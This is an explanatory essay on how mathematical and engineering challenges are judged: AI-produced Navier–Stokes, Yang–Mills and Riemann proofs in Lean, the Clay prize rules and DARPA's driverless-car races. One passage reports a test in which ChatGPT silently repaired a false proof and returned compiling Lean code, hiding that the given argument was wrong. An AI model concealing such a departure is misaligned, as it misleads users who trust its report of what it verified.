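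The difficulty is in the ring-shaped region around the core, where the vortex joins calmer fluid. This transition alone would require an infinite force at t = 1. OpenAI's agents added a sequence of fine pulses there. A tiny external force starts each pulse, the vortex amplifies it, and then viscosity damps it. The pulses carry momentum between parts of the fluid, and together they cancel the infinite part of the required force. Further corrections leave a force that is smooth even at t = 1.

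If the force stopped before t = 1, the proof would refute A as well. The flow at that moment would be smooth and confined to a bounded region, so it would be a permitted starting velocity, and it would then break down without any force. But the construction keeps starting new pulses up to the singularity, so the proof does not refute A.

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI had heard about his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method for the full problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

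### Was it a loophole?

One can fairly object that OpenAI used a loophole. Specialists had asked whether a fluid can break down on its own. The proof did not settle this, so A and B were still open on 9 September.

The objection is much weaker as a claim about what Fefferman intended. He wrote that he was giving solvers leeway, and the force is explicit in both breakdown statements. After OpenAI's announcement, he told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. He speaks only for himself, but nobody is better placed to say what the description meant. The force in the proof is also smooth and finite, so the infinite speed must come from the motion of the fluid.

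The forced problem also bears on A and B. Tao (2011) proved in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* that A and B would both follow if the periodic equations with a force were always well behaved in a certain technical sense. OpenAI's proof of D shows that they are not, so A and B cannot be proved this way, but it does not refute either.

Other reactions paid less attention to which alternative was chosen. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone, partly because of how mathematicians and AI models had produced it, and said that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, objected that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Tao regards solving such problems mainly as a means to mathematical understanding.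 Shortly before the announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances.

The unforced question stayed open for ten more weeks. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI to prove blowup for the unforced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, and had a Lean version of the proof. They first computed a flow that is approximately discretely self-similar, meaning that it repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

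Such a flow can finish infinitely many repetitions in a finite time. If u(x, t) solves the unforced equations, so does 2u(2x, 4t), which has half the size, twice the speed and a quarter of the duration. If the first repetition takes one second and each later one is a copy of the one before, rescaled in this way, the whole sequence takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds.

Specialists had been looking for an unforced singularity all along. It refutes A if the initial velocity decays fast enough in infinite space, and B if the flow is periodic. Tao does not say in his announcement which setting applies. He describes the paper as readable in principle, with a broadly clear strategy, but says it still needs a properly written proof. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had already produced a readable proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations.

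The strict and the loose question therefore turned out to have the same kind of answer, but this was luck, because the wording did not guarantee it. If unforced fluids always stayed smooth, a later proof of A would have met the official conditions just as OpenAI's proof of C did. The Clay Institute would have had two correct solutions, and most newspaper readers would have thought they contradicted each other.

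### Yang–Mills: two claims in one problem

To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, it is enough to prove any one of Fefferman's statements, but a solver of the Yang–Mills problem must prove both that a quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and that it has a mass gap. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem and also sat on the board that chose the seven problems.

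Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their equations in 1954 as a generalisation of electromagnetism. Light carries no electric charge, so two beams pass through each other, but the corresponding particles in Yang–Mills theory carry a kind of charge and act on one another. One version of the theory describes gluons, the particles that hold quarks together inside protons and neutrons.

The equations seemed to require charged particles with no mass, which nobody had observed. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), Yang recalled in 2019 that he and Mills had hesitated over this flaw before publishing. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar results earlier but kept them to himself because he could not believe in such particles.

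The mass gap would remove the difficulty for the theory in the Clay problem. A particle with mass m and momentum p has the energy

E = √(p²c² + m²c⁴)

where c is the speed of light. For m = 0 this is pc, which can be as close to zero as one likes. For a positive m it is at least mc². A theory has a mass gap if there is some positive Δ such that no state has an energy between that of empty space, counted as 0, and Δ. Nothing in the Yang–Mills equations has mass to begin with, so a gap would have to come from the way the particles act on one another. Something similar happens in ordinary matter. As Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, explains, the quarks' own masses make up only a small part of the mass of a human body, and nearly all the rest comes from the energy of motion and interaction.

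Physicists use the theory every day and experiments agree with it, but their calculations are approximations. A common method replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points, on which every quantity has a definite meaning, and then makes the grid finer. Nobody had proved that the results approach an exact theory that obeys the standard axioms, such as the rule that no influence travels faster than light. Proving that such a theory exists would not be enough to prove that it has a mass gap. The quantum theory of light on its own exists but has no gap, because light particles have no mass.

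In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains no quarks. DoNews reports that the announcement also covered Yang–Mills theory with quarks, as well as a unified theory that includes the Standard Model of particle physics. OpenAI left the checking to a group of five physicists and mathematicians chaired by David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the force between quarks weakens at short distances. Jaffe, who co-wrote the official question, helped to check the work as a member of the group.

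The group's main task was to check whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues described this check in early November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). They released the proof on 10 November, as Lausson reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026), though one part was still missing.

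On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The group wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The group also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

The official description helps explain how a theorem could be too weak in this way. The standard axioms apply to every quantum field theory, so satisfying them does not show that a theory is the one Yang and Mills had in mind. Jaffe and Witten therefore also required the theory to agree at short distances with the usual predictions, "as described in textbooks". Physicists know what this means, but a statement in Lean has to spell out the predictions. Someone has to choose which ones to include, and a theorem that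 includes too few may be true of some other theory.

The mass gap is still open, and so is the prize problem as a whole. Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material in the same statement but marked it as unassessed. Few physicists doubt that the gap exists, because computer simulations on grids show it clearly. If they were wrong, the problem's wording would also make a negative answer harder to prove. It requires a theory with a gap but does not rule out different ways of constructing the theory. Someone who proved that OpenAI's version had no gap would still have to rule out every other version, much as the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem had to cover every possible process.

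### How the board worded the problems

Jaffe described the drafting in a 2006 article, *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics*. The board preferred the simplest form of each question. It also planned a joint review of the seven write-ups, but the review never took place.

The preference for simple forms worked well for the Riemann hypothesis, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the most "classical and compelling" of the seven. The board asked about one function, although mathematicians had long conjectured the same of a large family of functions. This did no harm, because a proof for the whole family includes the simple case, and Alpöge's proof of November 2026 covers the family. The Yang–Mills description leaves out quarks, and the Navier–Stokes description leaves out walls and changes in density.

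The simplest question about Navier–Stokes would have left out the force as well. A joint review could easily have noticed that only half of the alternatives mention one, since a reader only has to put A next to C. The reviewers would then have had three reasonable choices:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the force from C and D | C becomes the exact opposite of A, and the problem is the one most specialists worked on |
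| Allow a smooth force in A and B | C is again the opposite of A, but a proof of smoothness has to cover every permitted force |
| Keep the wording and add a sentence | Solvers know that a forced singularity wins the prize even if the unforced question stays open |

Fefferman would probably have argued for the third, since he wanted to give solvers some freedom. It would have greatly weakened the loophole charge in advance.

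For Yang–Mills, reviewers could have asked how to treat a proof of existence alone. They might have split the prize, at the risk of paying for a construction that did nothing to solve the physical puzzle. They might equally have deliberately kept existence and the mass gap together, because nobody can prove a gap in a theory that has not been shown to exist. They could also have asked for a list of the textbook predictions.

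No reviewer in 2000 could have told the board how much the force would matter. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed in a singularity for Navier–Stokes, and he and Martínez-Zoroa developed their method two decades after the board met. A careful reader would have seen that C was logically weaker than the negation of A, but not that it would be settled first. The reviewers also could not have checked the translation into Lean, which was not written for another quarter of a century. A list of predictions would have given OpenAI a better formal theorem to aim at, but Douglas and colleagues would still have had to compare its definitions with the ones physicists use.

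## Who decides that a problem has been solved

The experts who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could report on its definitions, but only the Clay Institute can award the prizes for its seven problems. Most other problems have no judge, and a proof counts once it has convinced enough mathematicians. Those mathematicians may want to know that the proof is correct, meaning that the conclusion follows from the axioms. They may also want to understand it well enough to explain why the result holds and to use its ideas elsewhere. For most of history, nobody could check a proof without following it, but computers can now show that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it.

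### The Clay rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) warns solvers not to send in their work, because the institute accepts no direct submissions. A solution has to pass four stages:

1. It appears in a "qualifying outlet". This normally means a refereed journal of worldwide repute with a named editorial board, a published refereeing process and an entry in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications.
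2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians around the world examine the solution rigorously.
3. The institute decides whether mathematicians generally accept it. The institute may look at articles and books by independent researchers, at conferences, and at awards the solution has received.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The institute makes its decision after the committee has reported.

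The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its rules about where a solution must be published if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. It keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years and does not have to explain a rejection to the solver. It may reconsider a rejected solution only if new information comes to light, and only after another two years.

The rules treat negative answers differently from problem to problem. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, an answer in either direction goes through the ordinary procedure. For the other problems, a counterexample gets the same examination and can win the full prize if it effectively resolves the problem. If the problem remains open once someone rewords it or removes a special case, the institute may instead pay a small award from other funds, and the million-dollar prize stays available.

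The Hodge conjecture shows why the institute might want this distinction. It says roughly that certain features of a geometric shape come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. William Hodge originally allowed only whole-number combinations of the smaller shapes, and Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch found counterexamples in the early 1960s. Mathematicians then allowed fractions, and that version is on the Clay list. Under today's rules, Atiyah and Hirzebruch would probably have earned the small award. The rules do not cover a proof that the usual axioms cannot decide a problem, as happened with Cantor's question about infinite collections.

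### The Poincaré conjecture

The institute has awarded one prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether a closed three-dimensional space must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In the two-dimensional case, every loop on the surface of a ball can shrink to a point, but a loop around the hole of a doughnut's surface cannot.

Grigori Perelman posted three preprints online between November 2002 and July 2003. He used an equation that Richard Hamilton had introduced twenty years earlier:

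∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g gives the distances in the space and Ric(g) measures its curvature. Under this equation, a round sphere of radius r₀ shrinks so that r² = r₀² − 4t, and it vanishes at t = r₀²/4. Other shapes tend to become rounder, but a thin neck may pinch off first. Perelman showed how to cut such necks, cap the ends and continue the flow. He also proved that a space in which every loop can be shrunk to a point disappears in finite time. Reversing the cuts rebuilds the original space by joining spheres, which gives another sphere.

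Perelman's preprints came to about seventy pages and left many steps to the reader. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott worked through them and posted notes as they went, finishing in 2006. They found gaps and some mistakes, but Perelman's own methods could repair all of them. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a full account of more than three hundred pages in 2006, and John Morgan and Gang Tian followed in 2007 with a book of about five hundred. The Clay Institute co-published the book, and so helped to produce evidence it would later rely on when judging the proof.

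By August 2006 the International Mathematical Union was confident enough to offer Perelman a Fields Medal. The Clay Institute announced its prize on 18 March 2010, and Perelman refused it. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the interval between proof and prize at more than seven years. Mathematicians spent about half of that time writing out the proof. Because they checked it by explaining it, several of them could teach it by the time they agreed it was correct.

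Perelman never submitted the preprints to a journal. Without the power to relax the usual publication requirement, a judge would have had to ignore the only solution anyone had found.

### The Kepler conjecture

Hilbert's eighteenth problem includes the question of how densely equal balls can fill space. Johannes Kepler had conjectured in 1611 that nobody can do better than the way grocers stack oranges. In that arrangement, a cube of side a contains the equivalent of four whole balls of radius a√2/4, so the balls fill the fraction

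4 × (4/3)π(a√2/4)³ / a³ = π/√18 ≈ 0.7405

In August 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which he had developed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales reduced the infinitely many possible packings to about five thousand local arrangements of balls and used a computer to show that none of them could give a denser packing than Kepler's. This required solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. Hales submitted some 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

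The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After four years their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations because they had run out of energy. The journal published the written part in 2005, which gave the proof the standing of a refereed result even though the referees had never finished checking it.

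According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof was correct. In 2003 he started a project to write it in HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants like Lean. He and his collaborators finished on 10 August 2014. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The project uncovered errors in the original text, none of them fatal, and Hales reorganised much of the argument to make it easier to formalise. The formal proof therefore removed the doubt about Kepler's conjecture, but it did not verify the text that the referees had read.

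### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in the opposite order, with a formal proof and nothing for a referee to read. The zeta function begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

for s greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

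On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code contains no comments and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Alpöge works at Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, so outsiders had a further reason to want to check the work themselves.

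They already had a list of what to check. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

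A formal statement of a theorem can easily look right when it is wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n from 3 upwards. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice this, but errors are harder to notice in statements that rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of these definitions.

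The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. Counting 0 as a natural number does no harm, because n = 0 gives −2, the first of the known zeros. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but a function in Lean must have an ordinary value at every point. Since the statement was older than the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

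Compiling 17 million lines takes an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He would not vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Within a day, dozens of people reported that the Riemann proof compiled and that they had obtained the same exported file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

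Code can compile without proving the theorem its author claims. The author might have added the conclusion as an extra axiom, or redefined a term so that the theorem became trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem is identical to that statement. Sutherland also found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

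*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes AI agents as very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, had written two reports on such flaws in August. Lean has since added four kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. Although the original kernel checked that proof, a bug would now have to affect both programs to do any harm. Breitner, who developed con-leche with Claude, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had asked it to.

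Con-leche checked the whole exported Riemann proof in three and a quarter minutes, and nanoda, a kernel written independently in another language, took 28. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" in the proof and listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. Maier reports that the official kernel's run on the export was still going the next morning. This hardly matters, because by then that kernel had accepted all 175,187 files one at a time, and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) had repeated that check on other computers. Without anyone having to follow the argument, the volunteers got further in a day than Hales's referees, who were 99 per cent certain after four years.

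### The written proof and the checked proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper and as Lean code. Hansen, Bastounis and Circelli argue that the code does not necessarily certify the paper.

An AI system typically turns a written proof into Lean by drafting a formal proof with the written one as a guide, trying to compile it, and revising the draft until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't test whether the formal proof uses the same reasoning as the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the system can get a proof accepted only by departing from the written version.

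The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). In a small test, ChatGPT was given a false proof of this that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT silently corrected the factors and returned a Lean proof that compiled. A user who saw only that the Lean proof compiled would have concluded that the false proof was sound.

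They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes material. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere the code replaces an estimate of the pressure with a different one and proves it by another method. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The first difference probably doesn't affect the theorem, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order. But mathematicians look for lemmas in papers, and anyone who wants to use the sharper lemma elsewhere has to check its written proof.

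They also claim, more broadly, that faithful translation is in general harder than deciding whether any given program stops, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous in ways that no program can resolve. This rules out a program that always translates faithfully, but a patient reader can still compare one paper with one formal proof, which is how they found their own examples.

The objection does not apply to Alpöge's proof, because there is no written version for the Lean code to differ from. Rubinstein has begun writing one. His working guide, drafted with three AI systems, had 265 pages by 22 November and reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright and takes some of its inputs from the Lean code.

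### Correctness and understanding

The Clay Mathematics Institute has said that it wants more than a correct proof. In September its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the Navier-Stokes problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December the institute said Alpöge's announcement had enormous historic significance, but expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It added that its rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

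The rules require general acceptance but do not mention understanding. Torres cites a prediction by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it. The institute can still insist on understanding, because it alone interprets the rules. It also has time to decide, since even a journal article published on the day of the institute's statement could not win the prize before December 2028.

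The best argument for demanding a formal check is that mathematicians have accepted false proofs they thought they understood. Plemelj's flawed solution of Hilbert's twenty-first problem, for example, passed as correct for seventy years. Even a proof's author may be unsure of it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that one of his own proofs was "some very convoluted thing with many moving parts", and he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it. Johan Commelin led the team that did so. According to a presentation by the Lean project (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

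On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same generalised hypothesis, written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it. If those reports are right, the proof contained errors even though it was written in readable prose.

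Many mathematicians also need to know only that the Riemann hypothesis is true, not why. Thousands of published results assume it, and those that need no more than Alpöge proved became unconditional on 20 November.

Alpöge's theorems cover the zeta function and the related Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians conjecture that the same results hold for much larger families. To find out whether the method extends to those families, someone has to understand why it works. The Clay Institute chose its problems partly because it expected their solutions to bring new structures and methods, which are hard to learn from 17 million uncommented lines.

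Others value understanding for its own sake. Strogatz (2026), in *Wimbledon, the U.S. Open, and the future of mathematics*, calls mathematics "a human way of seeing and understanding" that is more than its results. Buzzard was blunter. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His remark is less telling than it sounds, because mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem for thirty years and had little left to learn from a formal version, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis they at least learned that it is true.

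Neither requirement can replace the other, and the Clay rules test both with the same procedure. The two-year wait used to give people time to find errors. Where experts agree on the formal statement, Lean now checks the proof in days, so the wait mainly gives people time to explain the proof and sort out the credit. The rules let the institute share a prize among several solvers and with people whose earlier work the solution depends on, but they include no reward for explaining a proof. The people who wrote out Perelman's proof received no share of his prize, and whoever makes Alpöge's proof readable is not guaranteed one either.

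## Challenges judged by a test: DARPA's races and contests

Mathematicians can disagree about whether to accept a proof that nobody understands. Engineers can sometimes avoid that argument by replacing a question with a test whose result anyone can see, even without understanding how the machine works. The question of whether computers can drive vehicles across rough country is vague because it doesn't specify the terrain, the speed or the amount of human help. In 2004 DARPA tested instead whether a vehicle could cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in less than ten hours, with nobody on board and nobody steering by remote control.

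A race can show that something is possible, but not that it is impossible. If every vehicle breaks down, the race shows only that those vehicles failed that day, whereas a counterexample disproves a conjecture permanently. DARPA announced a second race one day after the first ended without a winner.

The test is also narrower than the purpose behind it. DARPA wanted vehicles for military supply missions. It told Congress that a race would make teams combine sensors, software and machinery into a vehicle that worked reliably at 15 to 20 mph, which research on single components does not require. But a team only had to finish the course, and each course left out many of the conditions drivers face elsewhere.

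### The three races

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 53 miles of streets on a closed air base |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | Five, four of them within ten hours | Six, three of them without human help |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 h 53 min | 4 h 10 min |
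| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

The 2004 course ran from Barstow in California to Primm in Nevada. About three hours before the start, the organisers gave each team a CD with 2,586 waypoints, each with a speed limit and the width of the permitted corridor. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt et al., 2004) describes how Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team used those hours. The team had already collected about 650 gigabytes of maps and aerial images. A program drew a route through the corridor, and 14 people then corrected it section by section. During the race, the vehicle only had to use its sensors to adjust this route around obstacles the maps did not show.

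The Red Team's converted Humvee, Sandstorm, went farther than any other vehicle. It hit three fence posts and a boulder on the way, then left the road at a hairpin bend. It got stuck there, and the rubber on its front wheels caught fire. According to DARPA's summary, quoted in Engadget's *Grand Challenge Hijinks* (2004), a dune buggy got stuck in an embankment after 6.7 miles, and the California Institute of Technology's vehicle drove through a fence at mile 1.3 and could not get back. AFCEA's *Racing Toward Robotics* adds that another vehicle had covered six miles when the crew following it paused it, and it could not find the route again. By AFCEA's count, only 13 vehicles competed, because two teams withdrew just before the start.

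DARPA chose the starters more carefully for 2005. Its staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and invited 43 of them to an eight-day qualifying event, whose course included a tunnel that blocked satellite signals. The 23 best teams went on to the desert and learned the route two hours before they started. The route had more than fifty sharp turns and ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side.

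Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen, won at an average of 19.1 mph. DARPA gives its time as 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, fifty seconds shorter than the time in the team's paper. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and one from Louisiana also finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth finisher, a military truck called TerraMax, stopped overnight in the desert with its engine running and completed the course the next day, after almost 13 hours of driving at an average of 10.2 mph. Organising the race cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the prize.

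### Why vehicles finished in 2005

Before both races, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could complete the course. The Stanford team concluded that it should buy a good car and spend its effort on software and testing. It measured progress by the average distance between failures that required a safety driver to take over. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues report in *Stanley* (2006) that this distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005.

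Twenty miles was still far too little. If failures occur at random and a vehicle averages m miles between them, its chance of covering L miles without one is

P = e^(−L/m)

If a vehicle averages 20 miles between failures, its chance of finishing a 132-mile course without one is about 0.0014, or one in 700. An even chance requires an average of 190 miles. Stanley drove its last 418 test miles before the qualifying event without a failure. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore look to spectators like a sudden leap from failure to success.

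The courses also differed. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) quotes a DARPA manager as saying that the first course became considerably harder after five miles, with steep, narrow slopes. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and its hardest stretch came at the end, so comparing distances exaggerates the improvement, though it was real. No vehicle completed eight miles of the first course in March 2004, but in July 2005 Stanley drove all of it except the public roads, with six failures that would each have ended a race.

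DARPA had also made it harder to win with maps alone. At a conference for entrants in August 2004, an official warned that DARPA would place obstacles on the route and that "GPS navigation alone will not lead to success". Detailed planning still helped. The Red Team prepared its route by hand again in 2005 and came second, about 11 minutes behind Stanley.

### How Stanley found the road

Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. In the simplest version of the software, a spot counted as an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. But the car pitched and rolled on bumps, and the software never knew its tilt exactly. At a distance of 30 metres, an error of half a degree changes a point's calculated height by

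30 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.26 metres

which is enough to produce an obstacle on a flat road. On test data this rule marked 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground as blocked.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that these false steps grew with the time between the two measurements, because the error in the tilt drifts. They treated the error as random, with a variance proportional to that time, so the software reported an obstacle only when a real step of that height was probable enough. To set the thresholds, a person drove the car over clear ground. The strip under the wheels provided examples of road, and the strips on either side provided rough examples of obstacles. These changes reduced the false alarm rate to 0.002 per cent.

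The lasers' range was enough for driving at 25 mph, but the team thought the car would need to reach 35 mph. A camera could cover 70 metres, though no fixed rule for recognising a road works in every light and on every surface. Stanley's software learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had just found to be clear, then looked for the same colours farther away. It updated the colours continually and could adapt from tarmac to grass in less than a second. Because colour is an unreliable guide, the software never used the camera to steer. If it could not find 40 metres of clear road ahead in the camera's images, the car slowed to 25 mph.

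Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, concluded from the race log that Stanley could not have won without this method. The longer paper on the car makes a more cautious claim, estimating that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes without the camera. The second vehicle took about 7 hours and 4 minutes, so the race would have been close.

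Stanley, the winner, could not drive in traffic. When it caught up with one of the Carnegie Mellon vehicles, officials stopped that vehicle so that Stanley could pass it like a parked car. Stanley's software also could not tell tall grass from rocks.

### Boss and the closed town

DARPA added traffic in the Urban Challenge, held on 3 November 2007 at a former air base in Victorville, California. Each team received a map of the streets two days early but learned which checkpoints to visit only five minutes before its start. The 11 finalists shared the streets with one another and with 30 cars driven by professionals, according to DARPA. The finalists had to merge, park, overtake and wait their turn at junctions under California's traffic rules.

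Carnegie Mellon won with Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, divide its planning into three levels:

1. The mission planner compared all possible routes to the next checkpoint, using speed limits, known blockages and the time that manoeuvres such as U-turns take.
2. The behavioural system decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction. It also chose what to try when the car got stuck.
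3. The motion planner generated many short paths towards points ahead, some to the left of the lane's centre and some to the right. It scored each for smoothness and for its distance from obstacles and the centre line, and the car followed the best one.

Boss needed to predict where other cars would go, but it had only a crude way of recognising them. An object counted as a vehicle only if it had recently moved and was in a lane or car park. Boss could not tell a barrel from a stopped car, so it would wait equally long behind either.

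The team tested Boss over more than 3,000 kilometres and kept a playbook of over 250 driving situations to repeat after software changes. Urmson and colleagues warn that relying on such a playbook makes it too easy to "teach to the test", meaning to build a car that handles the rehearsed situations and little else. They added sessions in which other drivers drove normally, without a script. This helped, but they knew of no method that could prove such a car safe.

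Boss finished in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds, despite two needless U-turns. Stanford's Junior took about 19 minutes longer and won $1 million, and Virginia Tech's Odin came third and won $500,000.

The 2007 Urban Challenge was closer to real driving than the earlier races and needed more judgement to score, so the result was no longer obvious to everyone watching. The cars started one after another, and Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 officials judged them using the state's driver handbook. The officials worked through times and infractions overnight and announced the winner the next morning. DARPA's own accounts of the finish conflict. An archived page has Junior crossing the line a minute before Boss, while a later page has Boss first and Junior 19 minutes behind, probably because its author confused running times with the order of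 arrival.

### From the closed town to public roads

The streets in Victorville had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the weather was good. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon for a driverless-car project in 2009. The project became the company Waymo. In October 2020, 13 years after the Victorville race, Waymo opened the first fully driverless public taxi service, near Phoenix.

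Much of the remaining work concerned rare events, which a race is too short to reveal. On American roads, roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower. The Urban Challenge course was 53 miles long, so even six perfect runs would have given almost no evidence about whether the cars were as safe as human drivers.

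By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. In an analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But it had just paused all freeway driving in the US. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway driving had been available in only five of the company's 13 operating areas, though other outlets count 15.

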